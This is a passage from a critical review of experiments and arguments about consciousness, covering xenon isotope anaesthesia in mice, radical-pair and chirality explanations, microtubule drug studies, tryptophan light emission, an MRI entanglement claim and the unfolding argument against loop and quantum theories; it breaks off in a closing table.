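Xenon hardly ever reacts chemically, yet it anaesthetises flies, mice and people. It probably does so largely by blocking NMDA receptors, as ketamine does. Its isotopes are chemically alike but differ in nuclear spin.

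Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different xenon isotope. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, every mouse also breathed 0.50% isoflurane, a much stronger one. The team calculated how much xenon the mice would have needed without isoflurane.

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Calculated dose of xenon alone |
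|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

Mice could not breathe the last two calculated doses at normal pressure, because 99% xenon leaves almost no oxygen and 105% xenon would require more than one atmosphere of pressure. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two anaesthetics add up. The table implies that isoflurane supplied about 78% of the total effect and xenon the other 22%, so the calculation multiplies each measured xenon dose by roughly 4.6.

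The multiplication doesn't change the ratio between isotopes, which is about 2 to 3 in both columns. The uncertainties should have been multiplied too, but the ± figures are the same in both columns. With the uncertainties scaled up, the doses would be roughly 70 ± 19% for xenon-132 and 105 ± 32% for xenon-129, and these ranges overlap.

Because isoflurane produced most of the effect, the result is also sensitive to differences between groups of mice. Judging by the figures, isoflurane alone would work at about 0.64%. If one group needed 0.74%, it would seem to need 23% xenon instead of 15%, even if all xenon isotopes were equally strong. Chance could produce such a difference in one group of 20, but to explain the result it would have to affect both groups given isotopes with spin and neither of the others. This agreement within each pair is the best reason to take the result seriously.

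Differences in mass don't explain the pattern well. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ by less than one per cent in mass but by 29 percentage points in calculated dose, whereas xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ twice as much in mass and hardly at all in dose. However, both isotopes with spin were lighter than both without it. Testing xenon-130, which has no spin and is lighter than xenon-131, would separate the two explanations. If spin rather than mass explains the pattern, its dose should be close to 70%.

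Li and colleagues suggested that xenon-129 might partly cancel its own anaesthetic effect by taking part in conscious processing. Neven and colleagues, who link experience to the formation of superpositions, suggest that a xenon nucleus with spin could act as an extra qubit, enriching the experience that the gas is suppressing. But mice would also need more of an isotope that blocked its receptor less effectively, so the righting test can't distinguish a weaker anaesthetic from one that adds to consciousness.

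### Explanations that don't need quantum consciousness

Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, explain the difference through spin chemistry. A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron. When a reaction creates two radicals at once, the spins of their unpaired electrons can start out entangled in a singlet state, like Fisher's phosphorus nuclei. Nearby magnetic nuclei then make the pair switch back and forth between the singlet and triplet states. Because these states lead to different chemical products, a nucleus can change the outcome of a reaction even though its magnetic energy is tiny compared with body heat. Many biologists think birds sense the Earth's magnetic field this way.

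The proposed reaction takes place in the NMDA receptor, at the site where the amino acid glycine must bind before the receptor can open. Smith and colleagues suppose that a reactive form of oxygen takes an electron from the amino acid tryptophan there, leaving a pair of radicals. A xenon atom next to the oxygen draws away some of the oxygen's electron density. If the xenon nucleus has spin, it affects how often the radicals end in the singlet state.

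Smith and colleagues assumed that an isotope's anaesthetic strength is proportional to the number of radical pairs that react from the singlet state. Relative to xenon-132, the strengths calculated from the mouse doses are 0.71 for xenon-131 and 0.67 for xenon-129. They varied the magnetic coupling, the reaction rate and the rate at which the spins lose coherence, and found settings that reproduced both numbers within 0.08. Because they could adjust three quantities to match two numbers, the match shows little more than that the mechanism is possible. If the uncertainties in the mouse doses are as large as the scaling suggests, the tolerance around 0.67 would be about 0.27 and many more settings would fit.

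Radical pairs are a quantum mechanism, and Smith and colleagues say that entangled electrons could matter for consciousness, but their calculation doesn't require that. In one of their main examples, the pairs last only about 18 billionths of a second, and everything afterwards is ordinary chemistry acting on a receptor. The model predicts that the reaction's yield depends on the external magnetic field, so researchers could test it by anaesthetising mice in fields of different strengths.

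In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, Wang and Ozturk (2026) object that light creates the radical pairs in birds, while the inside of a mammal's brain is dark. Nobody has found pairs forming without light in the places where anaesthetics bind. Wang and Ozturk also object that body heat would destroy a large entangled state within milliseconds. This objection is weaker, because the model needs only two electrons to stay entangled for a tiny fraction of that time.

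Wang and Ozturk's own explanation relies on chirality, or handedness. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use just one. Electrons with one spin direction pass through such molecules more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk propose that this preference affects xenon nuclei through nearby electrons. Half the xenon atoms with nuclear spin would then more easily enter and less easily leave the site where xenon acts, while the other half would do the opposite.

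The amount of xenon inside falls only because the nuclei also change direction, which in the model takes about 1 second inside and 10 seconds outside. Atoms that entered easily soon become able to leave easily, while atoms that enter easily run low outside. Xenon with spin therefore settles at a lower concentration inside, and the mice need about 50 per cent more of it.

Unless chiral surroundings greatly strengthen a nucleus's influence, xenon nuclei probably can't produce the preference that the model assumes. Wang and Ozturk assume an energy difference of 50 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) between the two spin directions, based on measurements of electrons. In their calculations, the effect disappears below about 20 meV. The largest coupling that Smith and colleagues calculated between a xenon nucleus and a neighbouring radical corresponds to about 0.0003 meV, more than 100,000 times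 smaller than the assumed difference.

Wang and Ozturk suggest two simple experiments that would help decide among these accounts. One would dissolve natural xenon in oil and check whether isotopes with and without spin dissolve equally well. The other would apply pure isotopes to NMDA receptors and measure how strongly each blocks them. If xenon-129 blocked the receptors less, that could explain the higher dose without reference to consciousness.

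### Repeating the experiment in flies and organoids

No one appears to have published an independent repetition of the mouse experiment. Wang and Ozturk wrote in May 2026 that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether the result is reproducible. Neven and colleagues make the same point, noting that about two in three biomedical experiments can't be repeated successfully.

Neven's group planned to record the activity of neurons in the organoids with dense arrays of electrodes or optical sensors. The fly test was planned for Luca Turin's laboratory at the University of Buckingham. Xenon doesn't fully anaesthetise flies at normal pressure, so the researchers would raise the pressure until the flies stopped moving and compare the pressures needed for each isotope. Flies are cheap enough to test in large numbers. According to Scientific American, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation is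 paying for the work.

In 2024 the Allen Institute expected results within a few years, but none seem to have appeared yet. In 2026 Google announced a programme on quantum effects in biology. University of Arizona's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group* reports that Google.org committed $10 million to five universities. Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group* (2026) reports that the Arizona team will study how xenon isotopes affect anaesthesia.

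Turin had already reported that electron spin signals change in flies exposed to xenon. He took this as a sign that anaesthetics disturb the movement of electrons in cells. In Scientific American's *Electron Theft, Not Drug Effects, May Be How Anesthesia Knocks People Out*, the anaesthetist Michael Perouansky said the signals were real but might be unrelated to anaesthesia. He said researchers would at least have to detect the signals at normal temperature and pressure to establish a link.

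A positive result in flies would support the claim that nuclear spin affects behaviour. A positive result in organoids would show only that spin affects the activity of neurons, because an organoid has no reflex to lose and nobody knows whether it has experiences. Either result would make it more important to find the mechanism, but a receptor that responds to nuclear spin would explain both without changing the usual view of consciousness.

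### A drug that stabilises microtubules

If isoflurane causes unconsciousness by binding to microtubules, a drug that acts on microtubules might interfere with its effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, using epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stops microtubules from coming apart. They exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane in a chamber and timed how long each took to lose the righting reflex. They tested each rat three to six times before an injection of epothilone B and eight to eleven times afterwards. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

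After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer. The difference was 1.9 times the typical variation (Cohen's d), conventionally a large effect. When Khan and colleagues left out eight unusual measurements, the difference was still significant, but the confidence interval fell to 13–43 seconds.

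The sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which they judged too little to explain the 69-second delay. But the estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −10.5 to 14.5 seconds a day. The upper end would add 232 seconds over 16 days.

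Four rats tested separately without the drug also slowed down. By the end of a long series of sessions, they took 69 seconds longer than at the start, the same delay that Khan and colleagues attribute to epothilone B. After a 41-day break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the drugged rats. But the main group's times fell slightly before the drug, and the four undrugged rats tended to get faster between sessions only two days apart. The experiment had no group of similar rats that received dummy injections throughout, on the same schedule.

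The drug could also have delayed the loss of the reflex through ordinary effects on neurons or breathing. *Repositioning Microtubule Stabilizing Drugs for Brain Disorders* describes experiments in which the same dose of epothilone B helped rats regrow nerve fibres after spinal injury, and a single injection slowed the loss of synapses between nerve and muscle. Epothilone B stays in the brain for at least 16 days, long enough to change how neurons connect. If the drug slowed breathing, the gas would reach the brain more slowly, which would also delay anaesthesia.

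*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and Martyn, 2025) found the opposite effect with epothilone D, a closely related drug. Twelve mice received the drug every day for 14 days, and 12 others received salt water. Half of the treated mice lost the righting reflex at 0.75% isoflurane, while half of the untreated mice lost it at 0.97%, so the drug had made the mice more sensitive to the anaesthetic. At a fixed dose of 1.2%, the two groups took similar times to lose the reflex (p = 0.08).

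*Conscious active inference II*, a paper from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. The mouse study does support an interaction, but if stabilising microtubules protects rats from isoflurane and makes mice more vulnerable to it, the theory needs to explain which effect to expect. The species, drug and number of doses differed, and the rat experiment measured time while the mouse experiment measured dose, so the two results may be compatible, but neither confirms the other.

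Evidence from people is also weak. Breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, another class of microtubule-stabilising drug, had a larger rise in blood pressure when surgeons made the first cut and needed more opioid painkillers, but not more anaesthetic. Taxanes also enter the brain poorly, and pain signals from damaged nerves might explain the differences.

None of these drug experiments measured a quantum effect. At most, they suggest that microtubules influence how animals respond to anaesthetics, which could happen through their ordinary roles in supporting neurons and transporting materials inside them.

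### Light and energy in tubulin

Direct evidence of quantum effects in microtubules comes from experiments that shine ultraviolet light on tubulin in a test tube. Tubulin contains tryptophan, the amino acid in the radical-pair proposal. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light of about 280 nanometres and, a few billionths of a second later, emits light of a longer wavelength or loses the energy as heat.

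In 2023 Aarat Kalra, Scholes and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, measured how far this energy travels before it is lost. They added molecules that drain energy from tryptophan. When the energy passed between tryptophans more often, it was more likely to reach one of these molecules, and the glow faded sooner. They calculated that the energy spread over about 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, further than the standard theory of energy transfer predicts. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened this distance.

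The distance is still less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres. The energy also moves in a series of hops, which doesn't require a superposition spread over many tubulins. Anaesthetics shortened the distance, but they bind to many proteins, and changing a protein's glow may not change what it does in a neuron. A useful control would be to test similar molecules that bind to tubulin but don't cause unconsciousness. If they shortened the distance just as much, the result would not support a link with anaesthesia.

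In 2024, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues studied superradiance, in which many tryptophans share the energy of one photon and can release it faster than any of them could alone. They predicted this effect for networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubules. Their measurements agreed with the calculations in one respect, as tubulin re-emitted a larger fraction of the light it absorbed once it had assembled into larger structures.

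The predicted times range from hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) for the brightest states to tens of seconds for the darkest ones. The long times might seem promising for theories that need a lasting quantum state. But a dark state lasts that long only if emitting light is the sole way to lose energy. A tryptophan in water keeps its energy for about 3 nanoseconds and emits light about 13 per cent of the time. If it never emitted light, it would still lose the energy as heat after about

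3 ns ÷ 0.87 ≈ 3.4 ns.

A spike lasts about 300,000 times as long. If heat loss in a microtubule is similar, even the darkest state would decay long before a neuron could respond. In 2022 Jack Tuszyński's group reported that microtubules can also trap light and release it over hundreds of milliseconds, which is closer to the timing of neural events, and that anaesthetics shorten the delay. However, a long glow is evidence that energy has been trapped, as it is in paints that glow in the dark for hours, and not that a superposition has survived.

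These experiments also need a source of ultraviolet light. A photon at 280 nanometres carries about 170 times the typical energy of molecular motion at body temperature, so warmth alone almost never excites tryptophan. Supporters suggest that reactive oxygen in cells produces enough light, but they would have to show that this light reaches microtubules often enough to matter. *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter* (Pusuluk, 2026) is more cautious. It lists networks of aromatic molecules such as tryptophan among several places where classical or quantum correlations might affect how energy and charge move through neurons, and explicitly makes no claim of large-scale quantum cognition.

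There is reasonable evidence that light-driven collective effects occur in purified tubulin. Nobody has shown that they occur in a living neuron at a useful rate, that they alter its firing, or that they have anything to do with experience. Collective emission isn't uniquely quantum, since radio antennas transmitting in step also produce a stronger signal than they would separately.

### A claim of entanglement in brain scans

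The most direct claim of quantum effects in living people comes from *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions* (2022), by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez of Trinity College Dublin. They looked for entanglement using a magnetic resonance scanner, which records signals from the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mainly in the brain's water.

The experiment borrows an idea from research on quantum gravity. If two quantum systems interact only through a third system and become entangled, the third can't be classical, because a classical system can't create entanglement between them. Neven's group proposes to apply this reasoning to two qubits on either side of a piece of biological tissue. Kerskens and López Pérez used the nuclei in water as the two known systems and an unidentified brain process as the third.

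Kerskens and López Pérez suppressed the scanner's ordinary signals and looked for one that depends on pairs of spins. In most parts of the brain they found bursts that occurred in time with the heartbeat. The bursts resembled a known electrical response of the brain to heartbeats, had no counterpart in ordinary scanner measurements, and depended on whether the person was awake and aware. They concluded that they might have witnessed entanglement created by brain functions related to consciousness.

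The chemist Warren Warren, who helped discover signals of this kind in the 1990s, disputed the interpretation in the same journal in 2023. Such signals do come from pairs of spins, but physicists can calculate them classically by treating the water as an ordinary magnet whose field acts on its own nuclei, so they aren't evidence of entanglement. The go-between argument also requires that the two known systems don't influence each other directly, but the nuclei in water do, through their magnetic fields.

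Temperature makes entanglement even harder to establish. In a typical hospital scanner with a field of 3 tesla, only about ten more nuclei in every million point along the field than against it. The rest cancel out, so the state is almost completely random. In 1999 Samuel Braunstein and colleagues proved that states this random cannot be entangled when they involve only a few spins. The proof doesn't cover larger groups, but the experimenters would still need a test that rules out separable (unentangled) states, and an unexplained signal doesn't do that.

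The signal's link with the heartbeat may come from movement, because each beat moves blood and brain tissue, and movement affects scanner signals. Heart rate, breathing and blood flow all change when people fall asleep, so a signal that depends on them would also seem to depend on awareness. Even if the entanglement were real, the experiment would not show that neurons use it. The signal's change with wakefulness could reflect a process that produces consciousness or one that only accompanies it.

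## Can any experiment show that loops or qubits are what matters?

Most experiments so far have tested whether a process occurs in the brain, such as signals returning to V1 or energy spreading through tubulin. A theory of consciousness also needs evidence that the process produces experience, rather than merely accompanying whatever does. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that no experiment could provide this evidence for loops. Similar reasoning applies to quantum theories.

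### The unfolding argument

The argument is aimed at what Doerig and colleagues call causal structure theories, in which a system is conscious because of how its parts act on one another. Lamme's theory and integrated information theory (IIT) are their main examples. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) had presented an early version at a conference, directed at recurrent processing by name. They pointed out that the knee-jerk reflex runs through a loop with a single synapse, yet people aren't conscious of the processing. The 2019 argument has four premises:

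1. Scientists learn about a subject's experience from reports, or from other measurements that they have checked against reports.
2. For any recurrent network that runs for a finite time, some feedforward network gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment that compares only inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.
4. Researchers can't use brain activity to decide in advance which network is conscious, because they are still trying to find out how brain activity relates to consciousness.

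If supporters of a loop theory accept that the feedforward network is conscious, they concede that loops aren't necessary and the theory is false. If they deny it, they are claiming a difference that no experiment can detect, so the theory is untestable.

Doerig and colleagues don't mention finite time in their second premise, but *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) makes clear that a network can be unfolded only if it runs for a finite time, as every brain does.

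### Unfolding a loop

Suppose a single unit keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, a property called parity. At each step, it outputs 1 if either its previous output or the new input is 1, but not both. Otherwise it outputs 0. The unit needs a loop because it has to receive its own previous output.

To unfold it, we replace the unit with a chain of copies, one for each time step. Copy 1 receives the first input and a fixed 0. Copy 2 receives the second input and the output of copy 1, and so on. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the results are:

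| Step | Input | Previous output | Output of the looping unit | Output of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, from copy 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, from copy 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, from copy 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, from copy 4 |

The outputs match for all 16 possible sequences of four inputs, because each copy applies the same rule to the same two numbers. But no copy receives a signal from a later one, so the chain has a Φ of 0. A fifth input would need either a fifth copy or a connection from copy 4 back to copy 1, which would create a loop again.

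The same procedure works for larger networks, with a copy of every unit for every time step. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unfolding a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1) × n units. The parity unit needs only three extra copies. Unfolding a brain of 86 billion neurons, with one copy per millisecond, would take 86 trillion neurons for one second of activity and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for a 16-hour waking day.

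Doerig and colleagues also do the reverse, adding a device full of loops to a feedforward network, followed by a second feedforward network that undoes the device's effect on the signals. The behaviour stays the same, but Φ can be made as high as one likes. With a suitable device, a network could report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it was experiencing the smell of ham. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that this is possible because the process IIT identifies with consciousness needn't go with any particular behaviour.

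### Would the unfolded network fit in a head?

A feedforward version of the brain, with its loops unfolded, would be too large to fit in a skull. *Going in circles is the way forward* points out that even a realistic recurrent network can unfold into a feedforward one too deep to build, because a loop reuses the same connections, while the unfolded network needs a new copy of them for each pass. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no task requires recurrence, but agrees that loops save neurons and energy.

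Doerig and colleagues accept this and use it to explain why brains have loops. If processing information within a small skull requires loops, and conscious people process more information than unconscious ones, loops could be a good marker of human consciousness without producing it. This would also explain why the magnetic-pulse index inspired by IIT works in patients.

The copy's size makes the experiment impractical, but it gives no reason to think that the copy's reports would differ. Not every copy has to be large. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) demonstrates that a network with feedback can have a feedforward counterpart of the same size that goes through a matching sequence of states. (A philosophical zombie is a system that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience.) The paper doesn't show that a brain has such a counterpart.

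Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), object to the second premise because a recurrent network's output depends on its internal state as well as its input, so the network can stay active without input, as a brain does in dreams. But the unfolded network can do this too, for a limited time. If copy 1 in the chain receives a fixed 1 instead of a 0, every later output reverses, as it would if the looping unit had started at 1. Activity can then pass from copy to copy without outside input.

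Disturbing the networks can reveal a difference. A magnetic pulse that reverses the looping unit's output at step 2 also reverses all its later outputs. In the chain, a pulse to copy 2 at step 2 has the same effect, but a pulse to copy 4 then has none, because copy 4 hasn't yet received its inputs. Doerig and colleagues answer that a pulse is just another input, so one could build a feedforward network that responds to pulses as the original does. An experimenter could still compare the wiring. The dispute is then whether knowing the wiring helps anyone decide which network is conscious.

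### Evidence from inside the brain

Usher and colleagues think it does. They cite a proposal by the philosophers Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea to study consciousness the way doctors studied hepatitis. Doctors started with symptoms that occur together, such as fever and jaundice, then looked for the cause, which was often a virus. In this approach, reports play the role of symptoms, and a brain process that reliably goes with them could become evidence of consciousness in its own right.

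Usher and colleagues describe two tests of whether loops matter. Researchers would use magnetic pulses to disrupt the loops in volunteers, or in themselves, and see whether the experience changed. To test whether loops are sufficient, they would strengthen the loops of someone in dreamless sleep and see whether the person began to dream. Neither test assumes that the loop theory is true, so the reasoning isn't circular.

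However, a pulse that disrupts a loop also disrupts whatever the loop computes. The experience might change because the brain has lost a function, which a feedforward circuit could have performed equally well. To test whether the loop itself matters, researchers would have to replace it with a feedforward circuit that does the same job. Usher and colleagues anticipate this objection and limit their conclusion to humans. They think a feedforward robot would be too unlike us for anyone to know whether it was conscious.

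That limit doesn't deal with an example from Doerig and colleagues. In it, surgeons replace the parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain exactly the same spikes as before. The person still says "I hear the drizzle of the rain". Nearly all of the brain is human, so it would be odd to dismiss the report as the output of an alien machine. Yet if loops in the auditory areas produce the experience of sound, the person hears nothing and can't notice the loss.

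Usher and colleagues would trust a report only if the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, including brain structure. The implant removes the very resemblance whose relevance is in dispute. People will therefore distrust the report if they already accept Lamme's theory and accept it if they don't, so the experiment wouldn't settle the argument even if surgeons could perform it. It would still be awkward for the theory's supporters, who would have to say that the person was wrong about hearing the rain.

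### First-person evidence

Supporters of loop theories can also appeal to their own experience. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, called for a science of causal structure theories that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Usher and colleagues argue that if an awake person is attending to a clear, unmasked image, we can infer without asking that they see it, because each of us knows that we would see it in the same position. In their view, first-person knowledge is therefore part of the evidence, and reports would mean little without it.

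Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that science depends on measurement, and that experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They add that IIT undermines its own starting point. The theory begins with properties that people report all experiences to have, but if a system's experience can differ completely from its reports, such reports aren't trustworthy. Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false*, quotes their example of a robot wired so that, according to IIT, it always experiences the smell of coffee, whatever it claims to perceive.

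A feedforward copy of Tononi would list the same five properties of experience with the same conviction, but would have no experience. Tononi can answer that this casts no doubt on the experience that he or anyone else has. That seems right, but the copy would give the same answer.

White takes the doubt about reports further, arguing that a brain reports a red patch because information about the patch reaches the mechanism that produces speech, and that a brain with the same pathways but no experience would give the same report. If White is right, this problem affects every theory that relies on reports, not just those that require loops.

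### Does the argument also rule out its authors' own approach?

Doerig and colleagues recommend explaining consciousness by what a system does rather than how it is wired. They think the argument doesn't rule out Dehaene's workspace, because a feedforward network could perform the same function. In their sketch, each layer copies a piece of information to the next, and other networks can read it from any layer.

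Usher and colleagues object that we can't infer a system's internal steps from its behaviour any more than we can infer its wiring. For example, a program that adds 7 to a number and then subtracts 7 behaves like one that skips both steps. In 1981, Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that looks up a stored, suitable response to anything anyone might say to it. It could behave like a person without anything resembling a workspace. If reports are the only evidence, the claim that people have a workspace would be as untestable as the claim that they need loops to be conscious.

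Herzog and colleagues respond that if the workspace is defined by its function, the lookup machine has one too. Usher and colleagues have the better case, because nothing in the machine competes for a place in the workspace or becomes available to other systems, so saying it has one makes the term meaningless. But this only shows that the unfolding argument threatens more theories than Doerig and colleagues intended, which does little to support the claim that loops matter.

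### A dilemma for nearly every theory

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem. They divide an experiment's results into two parts. Experimenters infer what the subject experienced from reports and other behaviour, and use the theory to predict it from measurements inside the subject, such as a brain scan. A mismatch between the two counts against the theory.

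Suppose a woman looks at a red square and says "red", and a theory applied to her brain scan also predicts an experience of red. Then a system that also says "red" takes her place, but its internal measurements lead the theory to predict green. The experimenter infers red both times because the reports are the same, so at least one of the theory's predictions must fail to match the inferred experience.

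Kleiner and Hoel call such a replacement a substitution. Examples include unfolding a network, adding hidden units to an artificial neural network, and using an ordinary computer to run a program that imitates the woman. They prove that if the internal measurements can vary independently of the reports, there is a substitution for every possible report. In that case, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. The proof covers any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions.

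A theory could avoid substitutions by making experience depend only on reports, for instance by holding that people are conscious of whatever they can report. Its predictions would then always agree with the reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory, unless it is already false, can never be refuted, because the possible reports determine before any experiment whether it is false. They include behaviourism, which equates mental states with behaviour, and arguably the workspace theory in this group.

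Other sciences avoid the dilemma because they can independently measure the two things they want to relate. To test whether temperature depends on the motion of molecules, physicists can measure the motion with one instrument and the temperature with a thermometer. No such instrument exists for experience. The brain scan and the report both come from the same physical system, and the experience itself has no separate effect on either.

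Supporters of a theory could restrict the tests to humans. Kleiner and Hoel answer that the behaviour of an octopus in pain would then be no evidence about whether it feels anything, and that interventions such as magnetic pulses might produce substitutions even within human brains. The restriction seems too strict, but researchers can instead give different reports different weight. They could reasonably trust a woman who says "red" more than a lookup machine that says it, and trust an octopus to some degree in between. The theorem gives all these reports equal weight, so its assumptions don't justify calling the theory "already false".

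Kleiner and Hoel suggest looking for theories in which reports constrain the predictions without fixing them completely, but they know of no current theory that does this. Ganesh's reply, *C-Wars* (2020), defends the original unfolding argument. Herzog and colleagues cite it when they argue that nobody has proved that a workspace can be removed without changing behaviour, as has been proved for loops.

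### Imitating a quantum brain

A quantum theory faces a similar problem because a classical computer can imitate a quantum one. The classical computer stores the amplitude for every combination of 0s and 1s and updates the list after each operation. To simulate a measurement, it squares the amplitudes to get the probabilities and uses a random number to pick a result. For the entangled pair described earlier, it would print "both 0" half the time and "both 1" the other half.

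With enough time and memory, this method can reproduce the results of any quantum circuit to any accuracy. Like an unfolded network, the list it stores grows enormously. For 300 qubits, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Entanglement does allow a test that two separate ordinary computers would fail, because they can't exceed Bell's limit without exchanging messages. But a single computer that controls both readings can produce the right statistics, and so could a single machine imitating a brain.

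Suppose Neven's group is right that the formation of superpositions in the brain produces experience. A classical imitation of the brain would give the same reports without those superpositions. Its atoms would contain other superpositions, but not with the structure that the theory says determines what the person experiences. The theory is false if the imitation has the same experience, but no report could reveal whether it does.

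Penrose, unlike Neven's group, proposes that collapse selects outcomes in a way that no computer can simulate. If he is right, no classical machine can imitate the brain in every respect. But experimenters couldn't confirm this from behaviour, because they would only ever have a finite list of answers, and a computer can reproduce any finite list by storing it. They could show that a person outperformed a particular program, but not every possible program.

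Kleiner and Hoel mention another way to avoid the problem, in which experience changes physical events in ways physics wouldn't predict. The older proposal by Beck and Eccles is an example. If intentions raise the probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter, experimenters could in principle look for extra releases that ordinary physics doesn't explain.

The argument largely does not apply to two other proposals. Fisher's makes no claim about experience, so experiments can test it like any other proposal in biology. Burger uses simulated qubits for storage and arithmetic, and identifies consciousness with short-term memory. An ordinary computer could imitate these qubits, and Burger could accept that the imitation was conscious if it had the right kind of memory.

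### Entangling living tissue with qubits

Neven's group plans to start with the xenon experiments, then place a biological sample between two well-understood qubits at room temperature. As in Kerskens and López Pérez's brain scans, the sample would act as a go-between, so entanglement between the qubits would mean that the sample had carried the entanglement. The group suggests samples ranging from microtubules and single proteins to whole neurons and organoids.

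This is a well-designed test of a physical claim, provided the researchers can rule out a direct influence between the qubits. They would also need to repeat it with dead tissue and with salt water. If salt water worked equally well, the result would not depend on neurons. If only living tissue worked, the result would be remarkable, but it would show only that cells can carry entanglement, not that they use it to process signals. An organoid also can't report any experience, so the experiment couldn't show that the entanglement was related to experience.

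A negative result would be hard to interpret. Neven and colleagues don't commit to any particular qubits in the brain, so a failure with microtubules wouldn't rule out nuclear spins or the many other candidates. The outside qubits might also interact with the wrong part of the sample, or lose their entanglement at the connection. Supporters of Penrose and Hameroff could argue that a microtubule is isolated during its quantum phase, so an outside qubit shouldn't be able to reach it.

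### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

The final stage, which Neven and colleagues call the expansion protocol, would connect a person's brain to a quantum computer so that entanglement could spread between them. If the quantum system in the brain has N basic states and the one in the computer has M, the combined system has N × M. Joining three qubits in the brain to two on the chip, for example, would raise the number of basic states from 8 to 32. Neven and colleagues predict that the person would have a richer experience, and that researchers might eventually produce particular qualities of experience on demand.

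Nobody can yet entangle a brain with a quantum computer. Existing brain-computer interfaces carry electrical signals and aren't designed to preserve entanglement. Neven and colleagues suggest that future quantum sensors based on defects in diamond, used with light-based control of neurons, might make it possible. In Scientific American, Neven and Koch describe the experiment as purely conceptual and compare the expected effect to those of ayahuasca or psilocybin.

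Reports of unusual experiences alone would not show that the quantum part of the link matters, because psilocybin produces such experiences by acting on ordinary receptors, and people who expect their minds to expand may well report that they have. The researchers would therefore have to switch the quantum part on and off without the volunteers or the people questioning them knowing which setting was in use.

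Standard quantum theory also implies that, as long as nothing further passes between a brain and a chip, the person's reports cannot reveal whether the two are entangled. Suppose that one qubit in the brain is entangled with one on the chip, as in the pair that always reads "both 0" or "both 1". For comparison, the researchers let the chip's qubit decohere, which leaves a pair that behaves like the glued coins. In both cases, the brain's qubit reads 0 half the time, and no measurement confined to the brain can distinguish them. Because people speak, press buttons and form memories with their brains, they would give the same reports with the same probabilities in both cases.

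The chip can change a person's reports only by altering the state of some neurons, and that alone could change what the person says or remembers. Researchers couldn't avoid this problem by volunteering for the experiment, because their own memories of a richer experience would also depend on those neurons.

A reported change would still be good evidence that quantum states in the brain affect what people report, if it happened only when the quantum link was working and grew with the number of entangled qubits as the researchers had predicted. But it wouldn't show that experience arises when a superposition forms. Neven and colleagues acknowledge that Penrose's version, in which experience comes with collapse, also predicts a richer experience from the larger system. Dehaene could say that the chip had just put more information into the workspace.

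### What could count against each family?

Each family combines a claim about how the brain works with a claim that this produces experience. Experiments can test the first claim directly. Supporters of some theories have also named results that would count against them. According to the table of commitments compiled by Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene's theory would be challenged if people could experience two incompatible things at the same moment, and IIT would be challenged if the part of the brain that supports consciousness lacked the anatomy and physiology the theory requires. The Cogitate experiment contradicted predictions of both theories, but their supporters abandoned neither.

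For each family, the table below gives one observation that would count against its claim about the brain. A test of Penrose's formula with a heavy mirror would be more decisive for the quantum family, but it would affect only theories that rely on gravitational collapse.

| Family | Observation that would count against it | Can researchers make it now? | How supporters could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
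| Recurrent | People still see an image clearly when no signals return within their visual areas | Only in part. Masks and magnetic pulses disrupt returning signals, but nobody can show that none remain | Weak loops survived, or loops through other areas took over |
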